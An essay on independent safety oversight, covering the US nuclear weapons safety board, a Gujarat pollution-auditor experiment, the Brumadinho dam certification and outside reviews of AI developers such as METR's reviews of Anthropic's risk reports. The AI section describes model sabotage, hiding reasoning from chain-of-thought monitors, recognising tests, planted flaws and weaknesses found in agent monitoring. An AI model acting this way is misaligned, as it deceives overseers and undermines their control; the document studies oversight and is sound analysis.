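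The Board decided that the plan would not solve the problem. It repeated its recommendation and held a public meeting in December 2019, after which the department agreed to start again. In September 2020 the Board said the new plan addressed its concerns. It also praised the two staffs' frequent discussions during the rewrite.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, reported in January 2024 that it had completed every action. The Board then asked whether the changes had worked. NNSA presented its review of their effectiveness in December 2024, and the Board closed the recommendation on 30 January 2025.

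The work took almost five years, including 19 months at the start to agree a plan. A regulator could have set a deadline and punished delay, though it would also have had to settle the engineering. Still, the Board got a better plan by publicly refusing to accept the first one.

### Reviewing secret work

Pantex is subject to outside review even though much of what happens there is classified. Board staff with the right security clearances can see secret material, and the law entitles the Board to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work. The Board can publish its conclusions as long as it leaves out legally protected information.

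The Board carried out a formal investigation after workers made allegations about quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during handling. It sent the results to the department in October 2025 and released a public version, from which outsiders could learn that the Board had found 19 ways to improve safety and considered five of them most important.

Readers of such a report have to trust the Board's judgement of evidence they cannot see. Trusting it is easier when the reviewers do not work for the department and come from both political parties. The public can also check whether the department answers, and in this case the department missed the deadline of 15 April 2026.

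Checking documents for secrets can also delay criticism. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* says the Board stopped posting its weekly and monthly site reports in the summer of 2026 while it worked with the department on reviewing them for sensitive information. At least some findings have come out since, because ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) cites a September staff report on two narrowly avoided accidents at the New Mexico waste site.

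### The 2018 order

By 2017 the directors of the national laboratories, whose work the Board reviewed, were complaining that the department had let the Board become the de facto regulator of all the department's operations, including those unrelated to national security. The department then decided to replace its manual on dealing with the Board, a document the two agencies had first developed together in 1996. The Board's chairman received a draft of the replacement, Order 140.1, on 26 April 2018, and the department issued the order on 14 May.

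GAO later found that the order conflicted with the Board's founding law or with long practice in several ways:

- The department, and not the Board, would decide what information the Board needed.
- The department could withhold drafts and keep the Board out of internal deliberations.
- The Board could no longer oversee facilities that the department classed as less hazardous.
- Protecting "public health and safety" would mean protecting people outside a site's boundary, which left out the workers.

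The deputy secretary, Dan Brouillette, argued that the old manual had blurred the roles of the department, which owned and regulated the plants, and the Board, which advised it. His concern was reasonable, because an operator that lets its adviser make the decisions may stop feeling responsible for them. But the department could have made every decision itself without restricting what the Board saw.

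The order quickly affected the Board's work. Since at least 1993, the Board's staff had sat in when specialists at Pantex debated whether work on nuclear explosives was safe. In May 2018, NNSA told the Board's staff they could no longer attend. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that at a public hearing in August, Board staff described trouble getting information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and about safety at the plutonium plant there. Department officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety and refused to suspend the order.

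In September the Board's chairman wrote to the Secretary that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish" the Board's ability to do its job. The Secretary replied in December that the order did not hinder the Board at all.

Congress sided with the Board in December 2019, amending the law to give it "prompt and unfettered access" whatever a facility's hazard rating. The amendment confirmed that this access covered internal deliberations and that the Board's mission included protecting workers. The Secretary could now refuse information only to people who lacked the right clearance or did not need the information for their duties. Both agencies also had to report refusals to Congress every six months.

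NNSA let the Board's staff back into the Pantex meetings in April 2020, as observers on a trial basis. In June the department replaced the order with one that dropped the provisions GAO had criticised. The two agencies signed a further agreement on access in February 2022. ExchangeMonitor (2022) reports that the department refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, and DNFSB (2025) reports no refusals for the first half of 2025.

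The Board had therefore recovered its access, but Congress took 19 months to change the law. Congress could at least see what was happening, because the Board had held hearings and published its objections.

### One member and a new dispute

The Board needs three members for a quorum and has not had one since January 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that the Board's acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left in October 2025 when his second term ended. Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, became the only member, and she was still signing the Board's letters alone in July 2026. The 2019 law that restored the Board's access also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired.

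The Board lost the power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum, as The Spokesman-Review had warned it would. Its last recommendation dates from January 2024. The inspectors have kept working, and before he left, Summers authorised senior staff to issue reporting requirements. But some department officials now say they need not respond to certain requests because the Board has no quorum. The Board rejects this reading of the law.

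The Board's access began to shrink again in late 2025. On 10 March 2026 two senior officials, one of them Sosson, sent the department's site managers a memorandum about the Board. The Board published the memorandum with its own objections (DNFSB, 2026). It told staff to cooperate with requests within the Board's authority, but to hand over nothing and refer the matter to headquarters if they thought a request might fall outside that authority. It also told them not to share draft safety standards, because the department holds that the Board may review only standards already in force.

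The Board replied that Congress had rejected the same argument about drafts in 2019. The memorandum also cited the rule that keeps the safety of atomic weapons outside the Board's functions, but omitted the next sentence, which gives the Board access to whatever weapons information it needs. The Board has the stronger case on both points. Advice on a safety rule is also most useful while the rule is still a draft, and the law already forbids the Board from publishing confidential deliberations.

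In its report to Congress in July, DNFSB (2026) called its difficulties with access the most significant in its history and listed eight outright refusals in six months. NNSA would not hand over the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules for two projects at Pantex, saying the reviews were for internal use only. It also kept the Board's staff out of a regular call about safety at its sites and out of meetings on planned nuclear experiments in Nevada.

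The department did not cite a missing security clearance as a reason for any of these refusals. It had also suspended its help with a review of electrical testers used on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be dangerous, while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction. The dispute was still unresolved in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) covered the restrictions in Nevada.

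### Can a duty to answer replace the power to order?

Congress hoped that a Secretary who had to explain himself in public would find it hard to dismiss good advice. This seems to have worked for a long time. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an undated guide to the agency, states that the department had never formally rejected a recommendation. GAO counts at least seven recommendations on workers' safety since 1990, all of which the department accepted. The laboratory directors' complaint in 2017 that the board was a de facto regulator is further evidence that managers could not easily ignore it.

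Four more recent recommendations had mixed results:

| Recommendation | Subject | Issued | Answer | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-1 | Accident controls at Pantex | February 2019 | Accepted | Work finished January 2024 |
| 2019-2 | Plants at Savannah River that handle tritium, a radioactive gas | 2019 | Rejected | The Board demanded annual reports instead |
| 2020-1 | The department's nuclear safety rules | February 2020 | Accepted, at least in part | 11 of 17 steps done by October 2024; work on rules then paused |
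| 2023-1 | Moving radioactive material within a site | January 2024 | Accepted, at least in part | Plan issued October 2024; one of six items delivered by September 2025 |

Counting accepted recommendations tends to overstate the Board's success. The Secretary comments on each draft, so the Board can drop or soften what he is likely to refuse, and he can accept a recommendation but delay the work. The Board made the last recommendation in the table partly because Los Alamos had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle carrying radioactive material going off a cliff. Twenty months later, the department had delivered a summary of how widespread the problem was and had paused its work on new standards to deal with executive orders from the president.

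After the department rejected the Savannah River recommendation, the Board still used its binding reporting requirements to ask for yearly reports on safety improvements there. The department supplied a report and a briefing in May 2025 but missed the next deadline, in April 2026.

The law has no penalty for missing such deadlines. In the first half of 2026, according to DNFSB, the department answered three reporting requirements and met none of the commitments in its plans that were due or overdue. The Secretary also did not respond when the Board asked him to explain the refusals of access. The Board could only tell Congress, which has many other demands on its attention.

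The Board can still draw attention to danger. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the Board told Congress about a fire in June at the laboratory's plutonium plant. The fire started in a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. It was the fourth preventable glove-box fire since 2023, and most of the plant's glove boxes lack the required automatic fire suppression. An inspector with the power to stop work could have kept the unprotected boxes out of use until someone fixed them.

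A duty to answer therefore works fairly well only if the department cares about its reputation or fears Congress. Requiring the Board's approval before a plant could start up would have made more difference than giving the Board legal power to issue orders, which it could not have used without a quorum. If the department had needed the Board's approval, it would have had its own reasons to answer the Board's questions and to want the Board's empty seats filled.

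## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they check

The contractors at US nuclear weapons sites cannot choose or replace the Safety Board's members. Most private auditors have less protection, because the company they check picks them, pays them and can hire someone else next time. Offshore oil operators and chemical manufacturers hire their auditors this way, and the AI developers that signed the accord are due to do the same.

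These auditors have an obvious reason to be lenient, but it is hard to know how often they are, because readers of a favourable report usually cannot tell whether the company is safe or the auditor was generous. In India, a group of economists found out by repeating the auditors' measurements.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study run with the pollution regulator in the industrial state of Gujarat. The state's High Court had introduced yearly audits in 1996 for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the study hired a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator.

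The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

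#### Changing who chose and who paid

The study covered all 473 plants that qualified for private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund and nothing from the plant.
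3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

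Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors there. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

#### How many reports were false

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from their boilers, but the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors reported dust levels between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit at 73 per cent of plants, while the colleges found levels in that range at only 19 per cent. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it is within the limit but not suspiciously low. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

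The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants they had not chosen and could not lose as clients, so better firms joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules put 39 per cent of plants just under the dust limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat readings.

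About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution.

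The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest reports reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator rarely threatened a plant with closure or cut off its electricity for a reading slightly over a limit, but it did one or the other in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

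#### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the repeat readings together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. When they added the accuracy bonus a year later, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But they did not randomise the bonus separately, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

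Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors earned a higher fee but no one repeated their readings, they could pocket the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, repeat readings would do little to stop plants from preferring lenient ones. This argument is not an experimental result, but it seems right to me.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. It also covered only small and medium-sized plants in one Indian state, so we can't infer from it how common false reports are elsewhere.

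### The Brumadinho dam

Another team can recheck a chimney's emissions within days, but an engineer who certifies a dam has to judge whether it might collapse. If that judgement is wrong, people may not find out until the dam collapses.

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding waste from an iron-ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil. The mine belonged to the Brazilian company Vale. Estado de Minas' *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre* (2026) gives the death toll as 270, while the victims' families count 272 because two of those killed were pregnant.

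Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable. According to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), it did so despite documented signs of serious problems. ECCHR, a human rights organisation, and victims' relatives together filed a criminal complaint in Germany.

#### What the certifier's engineers knew

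Brazilian investigators obtained an email that Makoto Namba, an engineer at the subsidiary, sent colleagues in May 2018. Namba expected the dam to fail a check for liquefaction, in which wet mining waste suddenly starts to flow like a liquid. The check produces a safety factor, the ratio of the dam's strength to the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the verge of collapse, and Namba gave the minimum for passing as 1.3.

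He wrote that, strictly speaking, the firm could not sign the stability declaration, and that without it the mine would have to stop work at once. He also predicted that Vale would pressure the engineers and ask whether they would sign anyway. The firm's study calculated a safety factor of 1.09, and its engineers accepted a lower minimum and signed the declaration.

After the collapse, Namba told the police that a Vale manager had asked him whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign. He said he had taken this as pressure to sign or risk losing the contract. State prosecutors also alleged that Vale had moved the work away from another consultancy, Potamos, after it calculated a similarly low safety factor. The criminal courts have not yet ruled on these allegations.

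TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. Its lawyers blamed the collapse on drilling and blasting at the mine that day, which they said were Vale's responsibility (AP, 2021). Vale pointed out after the collapse that TÜV SÜD had certified the dam. Even if drilling set off the collapse, the certificate could still have been wrong, because a dam with a proper safety margin should survive ordinary work at the site.

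If Namba's account is accurate, TÜV SÜD had the access to discover the danger and, in practice, the authority to stop the mine. But that authority was also why Vale needed its signature so badly. Giving auditors more authority can therefore put them under more pressure, unless the company also loses the power to replace them. Boeing's delegated staff had a similar problem.

#### The court cases in 2026

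Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021) reports that Brazilian prosecutors charged TÜV SÜD with environmental crimes and five of its workers with homicide in 2020. The case then stalled over which court should hear it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026) reports that criminal hearings for 17 defendants began on 23 February 2026. They are scheduled to run until May 2027 (ECCHR, 2026).

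Brazil's Superior Court of Justice also reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fábio Schvartsman, in the first half of 2026. A lower court had dismissed it in 2024 for lack of evidence that he was involved (Agência Brasil, 2026). In June, *Brumadinho* (Costa, 2026) reported that the Superior Court was considering requests that could invalidate the criminal proceedings.

In Germany, about 1,500 people are claiming some €600 million in total from TÜV SÜD, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*. The Munich court scheduled hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December 2026. *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento, 2026) reports that the engineers who certified the dam were due to testify.

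Munich prosecutors have not charged anyone. They expect to finish their investigation by early 2027, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to have someone else, such as a regulator or an industry body, choose the auditor, so that the company can't look for a lenient one. The assigned auditor may know little about the company's business, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn. Random assignment also requires plenty of qualified audit firms. Gujarat had 42 in the first year of the experiment. In a field with only three or four, an auditor can expect to meet the same companies again and may want to stay on good terms with them.

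When auditors are paid from a common pool, their income doesn't depend on any one company's goodwill. In Gujarat the flat fee was nearly twice what plants normally paid, largely because it covered the cost of actually doing the audit. The researchers estimated that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including repeat readings and pollution equipment, and very tentatively put the benefits at $7,300.

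The pool that pays for AI audits also needs a source of money. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, regulators, large customers and an industry-wide levy, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. An insurer would want an accurate assessment, though mainly of the losses it covers. A compulsory levy would have the same strengths and weaknesses as the fees reactor owners pay the NRC.

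Compulsory rotation is cheaper to organise, but each new auditor has to learn the company from the beginning. It also does little on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but its auditors still filed false reports because the next plant would also choose its own auditor. At Brumadinho, if the prosecutors are right about Potamos, a change of consultant was part of the problem. Rotation makes much more sense if the company does not choose the replacement.

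Checking an auditor's work by repeating it requires a second, independent team, but that team need not repeat all of it. In Gujarat, repeating a random fifth of the readings was enough to worry auditors. Repeat checks work best for things that the second team can measure in the same way soon afterwards. A second engineer could have checked the calculation for the Brumadinho dam and asked why a safety factor of 1.09 was acceptable. But competent engineers can disagree about such questions, so a different answer would not prove dishonesty. A bonus for matching the second opinion might also encourage auditors to give the conventional answer instead of their own.

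Legal liability gives certifiers a reason not to sign when they have doubts, because they could have to pay for the harm. But establishing liability can be slow and uncertain. In the Munich case, nearly eight years after the collapse, the court is still examining whether TÜV SÜD is liable, and the company disputes its cause. A small consultancy could go bankrupt instead of paying. Liability can also drive auditors out of dangerous fields, where they are most needed. By 2021 TÜV SÜD had stopped offering dam safety inspections.

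An overseer of auditors can withdraw their accreditation when they do poor work. The United States created such a body for the auditors of listed companies in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. The body decides who may carry out audits, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with standards that the government approves. It would need expert staff, who might otherwise be doing audits, and its own evidence of auditors' poor work. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but without repeat readings it had little basis for identifying them.

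I would prioritise having outsiders assign the auditors and having the auditors' work rechecked, although we can't tell from the Gujarat experiment whether these were its most important parts. An auditor assigned by an outsider has no need to please the company, but can still be lazy if nobody rechecks the work. If the company chooses the auditor, it can keep looking for the most lenient one who passes the rechecks.

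### Where company-paid auditors do well

Companies in many fields pay their own inspectors without regular disasters. Manufacturers, for example, pay laboratories to test electrical goods, toys and machinery. Brundage and colleagues note that the safety mark of one testing organisation, UL, appears on 22 billion products a year. Retailers and insurers ask for these marks, which they would not do if payment by the company always corrupted the inspector and made the marks worthless.

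Product testing, however, has several other safeguards. The tests follow detailed standards, and another laboratory can buy the same model of kettle and repeat them. In the European Union, manufacturers can certify many products themselves, but they must keep technical records and accept legal responsibility. Riskier products need an accredited outside assessor. Authorities also check products on sale and can order recalls, and customers report dangerous faults such as fires. These checks may expose a careless laboratory before many people are hurt.

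There are fewer such chances with dams. A dam that is close to failure can stand for years, and its yearly certificates look correct until it collapses. TÜV SÜD also certifies ordinary products, so the contrast probably depends less on the kind of firm than on how easily others can check its work.

It also matters whether the company wants to know the truth. Many companies hire security experts to try to break into their computer systems. A company that does this to protect itself gains nothing from a tester who overlooks a weakness, because a criminal may find it later. It has less reason to want a thorough test if it mainly needs a certificate to show a regulator or a customer. Vale would also have been better off learning that its dam was about to collapse, but it had to weigh an uncertain disaster against the certain cost of stopping the mine.

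Financial auditing is a more awkward example for both sides. Companies choose and pay their auditors, yet investors still find the accounts useful. Auditors work to detailed professional standards, and in the United States they have had an overseer since 2002. But Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, citing Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a very valuable reputation to protect as one of the world's five largest accounting firms, but this did not prevent the audit failure.

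Credit ratings offer some evidence that the problem extends beyond outright fraud. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

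## What AI developers have let outsiders review so far

AI developers have mostly let outside reviewers in voluntarily, and each has negotiated its own terms. One reviewer may spend eleven weeks at a developer's offices, while another only comments on a single document. The White House accord is supposed to hold six companies to a common minimum, but it lets them decide most of the terms.

### The accord's four layers

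The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in ways nobody intended.
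2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. A partnership with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees this work, hears from the internal teams and the outside reviewers, and follows up on the issues they identify.

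The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover very different reviewers. An accounting or consulting firm might check that a control exists and that staff use it, while a technical evaluator might try to get a model past it. Either way, the reviewer only has to check that the controls work "as intended", so a company with modest controls could pass.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed to some in a meeting with the administration's AI task force, as Stan reports:

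| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have its minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

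The companies have to hire their auditors a month before their standards are due. That could be useful if the auditors can criticise the draft standards, but the timetable doesn't require this.

The accord does not specify what the auditor may see or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings. Each company chooses its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. Stan points out that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no penalty for missing the deadlines it does set. A company could therefore comply by signing a contract on 31 December for a narrow review that it never publishes.

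#### Earlier promises

At the White House in July 2023, seven AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, jointly committed to security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". O'Brien and Miller reported for AP that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies that had signed these commitments, using what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average was 52 per cent overall and 17 per cent for protecting model weights. Some companies may have been doing more than they disclosed, especially on security, so the scores measure openness better than they measure safety.

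At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out when a model would be too dangerous to release. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing the risks. Four more companies signed later, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework by the end of 2025. Publishing a framework is much easier, however, than letting someone check whether the company follows it.

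### METR's review of a sabotage report

The most detailed public record of outside review in AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and these companies have given it access to their models free of charge. Its money comes from donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. It has reviewed Anthropic more often than any other developer.

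In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the "sabotage risk" from two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model would act on its own, against the company's wishes, in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant a hidden weakness in the company's code or corrupt the data used to train its successors. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible.

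According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR a draft of the full report on 20 August 2025, including the passages it planned to withhold from the public. Anthropic also supplied a critique by one of its own teams, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds.

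METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment depended on, such as that no one had trained the model to hide an ability. Anthropic had to confirm or correct each one. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers, and METR could also approach other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had done only one interview, whereas the Baker panel at BP did more than 700. The one employee METR interviewed gave an account that broadly matched Anthropic's.

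#### An answer that changed

One item on the checklist concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic can look for harmful plans in this text, but if training penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out.

Anthropic first answered that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Like BP's refinery at Whiting, the company already had the relevant information but needed an outsider to ask about it.

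#### What METR disputed

METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with some of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its plans on complex tasks, partly because it would have to work them out in text that monitors could read. METR replied that hiding a bad goal and recognising a test might both be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down. If Opus 4 could recognise tests this way, its good behaviour in them was weaker evidence than Anthropic thought.

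METR was also unimpressed by some experiments in which auditors found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. It thought the flaws were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them revealed little about whether Anthropic would catch a subtle one. Anthropic had also not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data.

An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the published version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. METR agreed with the conclusion partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited, so its agreement offered less reassurance about more capable models.

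#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic removed some technical details about how it filters training data, how it trains its models and how one generation differs from the next, as well as the status of some internal research. It said the details could help people misuse AI or help its competitors. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found the cuts small, clearly marked and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a partial summary of the comparison between models that it had removed.

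Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, under a confidentiality agreement, but made no changes. The arrangement worked well because Anthropic cooperated. METR could not verify some of Anthropic's figures, such as its estimates of how much more computing had gone into one model than another. A single interview would probably not have exposed a company that was lying.

### The risk reports of 2026

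Anthropic continued the arrangement in March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. The same month, a METR employee finished three weeks of trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim could still be true, so this criticism does not imply that the model is dangerous. METR published the original review and an updated version in May, and said it expected Anthropic to change the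 public report in line with the updated version (METR, 2026).

In August Anthropic published its next risk report, 186 pages covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary aimed at security specialists, notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter meant to block chemical and biological misuse. METR reviewed two sections of the report and had very different access for each.

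#### The section on misalignment

METR's reviewers assessed the section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could test the report's reasoning but could not compare it with the underlying evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

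#### The section on automated research

For the section on automated research and development, METR had the private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. An AI that speeds up AI research is a concern because new dangers could arrive faster than the safeguards against them, so Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

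The disagreement was partly about wording. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

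A reader of the public sentence would have thought that Anthropic was comfortably below two, although nothing in the sentence was clearly false. Only someone with the private report could have known how close to two it was. Brundage and colleagues' distinction between a company's claims and its evidence matters most in cases like this, where defensible wording leaves the wrong impression.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

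On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing inspectors at the largest banks, but those inspectors work for a government that can punish the bank.

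Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the new terms. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

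In return, METR has to keep a lot secret. It sorts confidential information into six levels (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Attackers nevertheless stole one of METR's access keys in 2026. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes it lost nothing sensitive, but a developer might cite the theft as a reason to share less.

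#### What METR saw and found

The most intensive review so far was METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge.

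METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many test scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

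METR still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. A company that can narrow a review under way can steer it away from an awkward subject, whether or not that was Anthropic's reason.

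METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work. Such conflicts will be hard to avoid while so few people have the necessary expertise and the companies under review are eager to hire them.

#### Most of the best evidence removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company explains that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not describe.

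Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If faster AI research is dangerous, a report on how one company achieved it could make the danger worse. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason and remove the same passages, and no third party decided whether the redactions were necessary. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in future.

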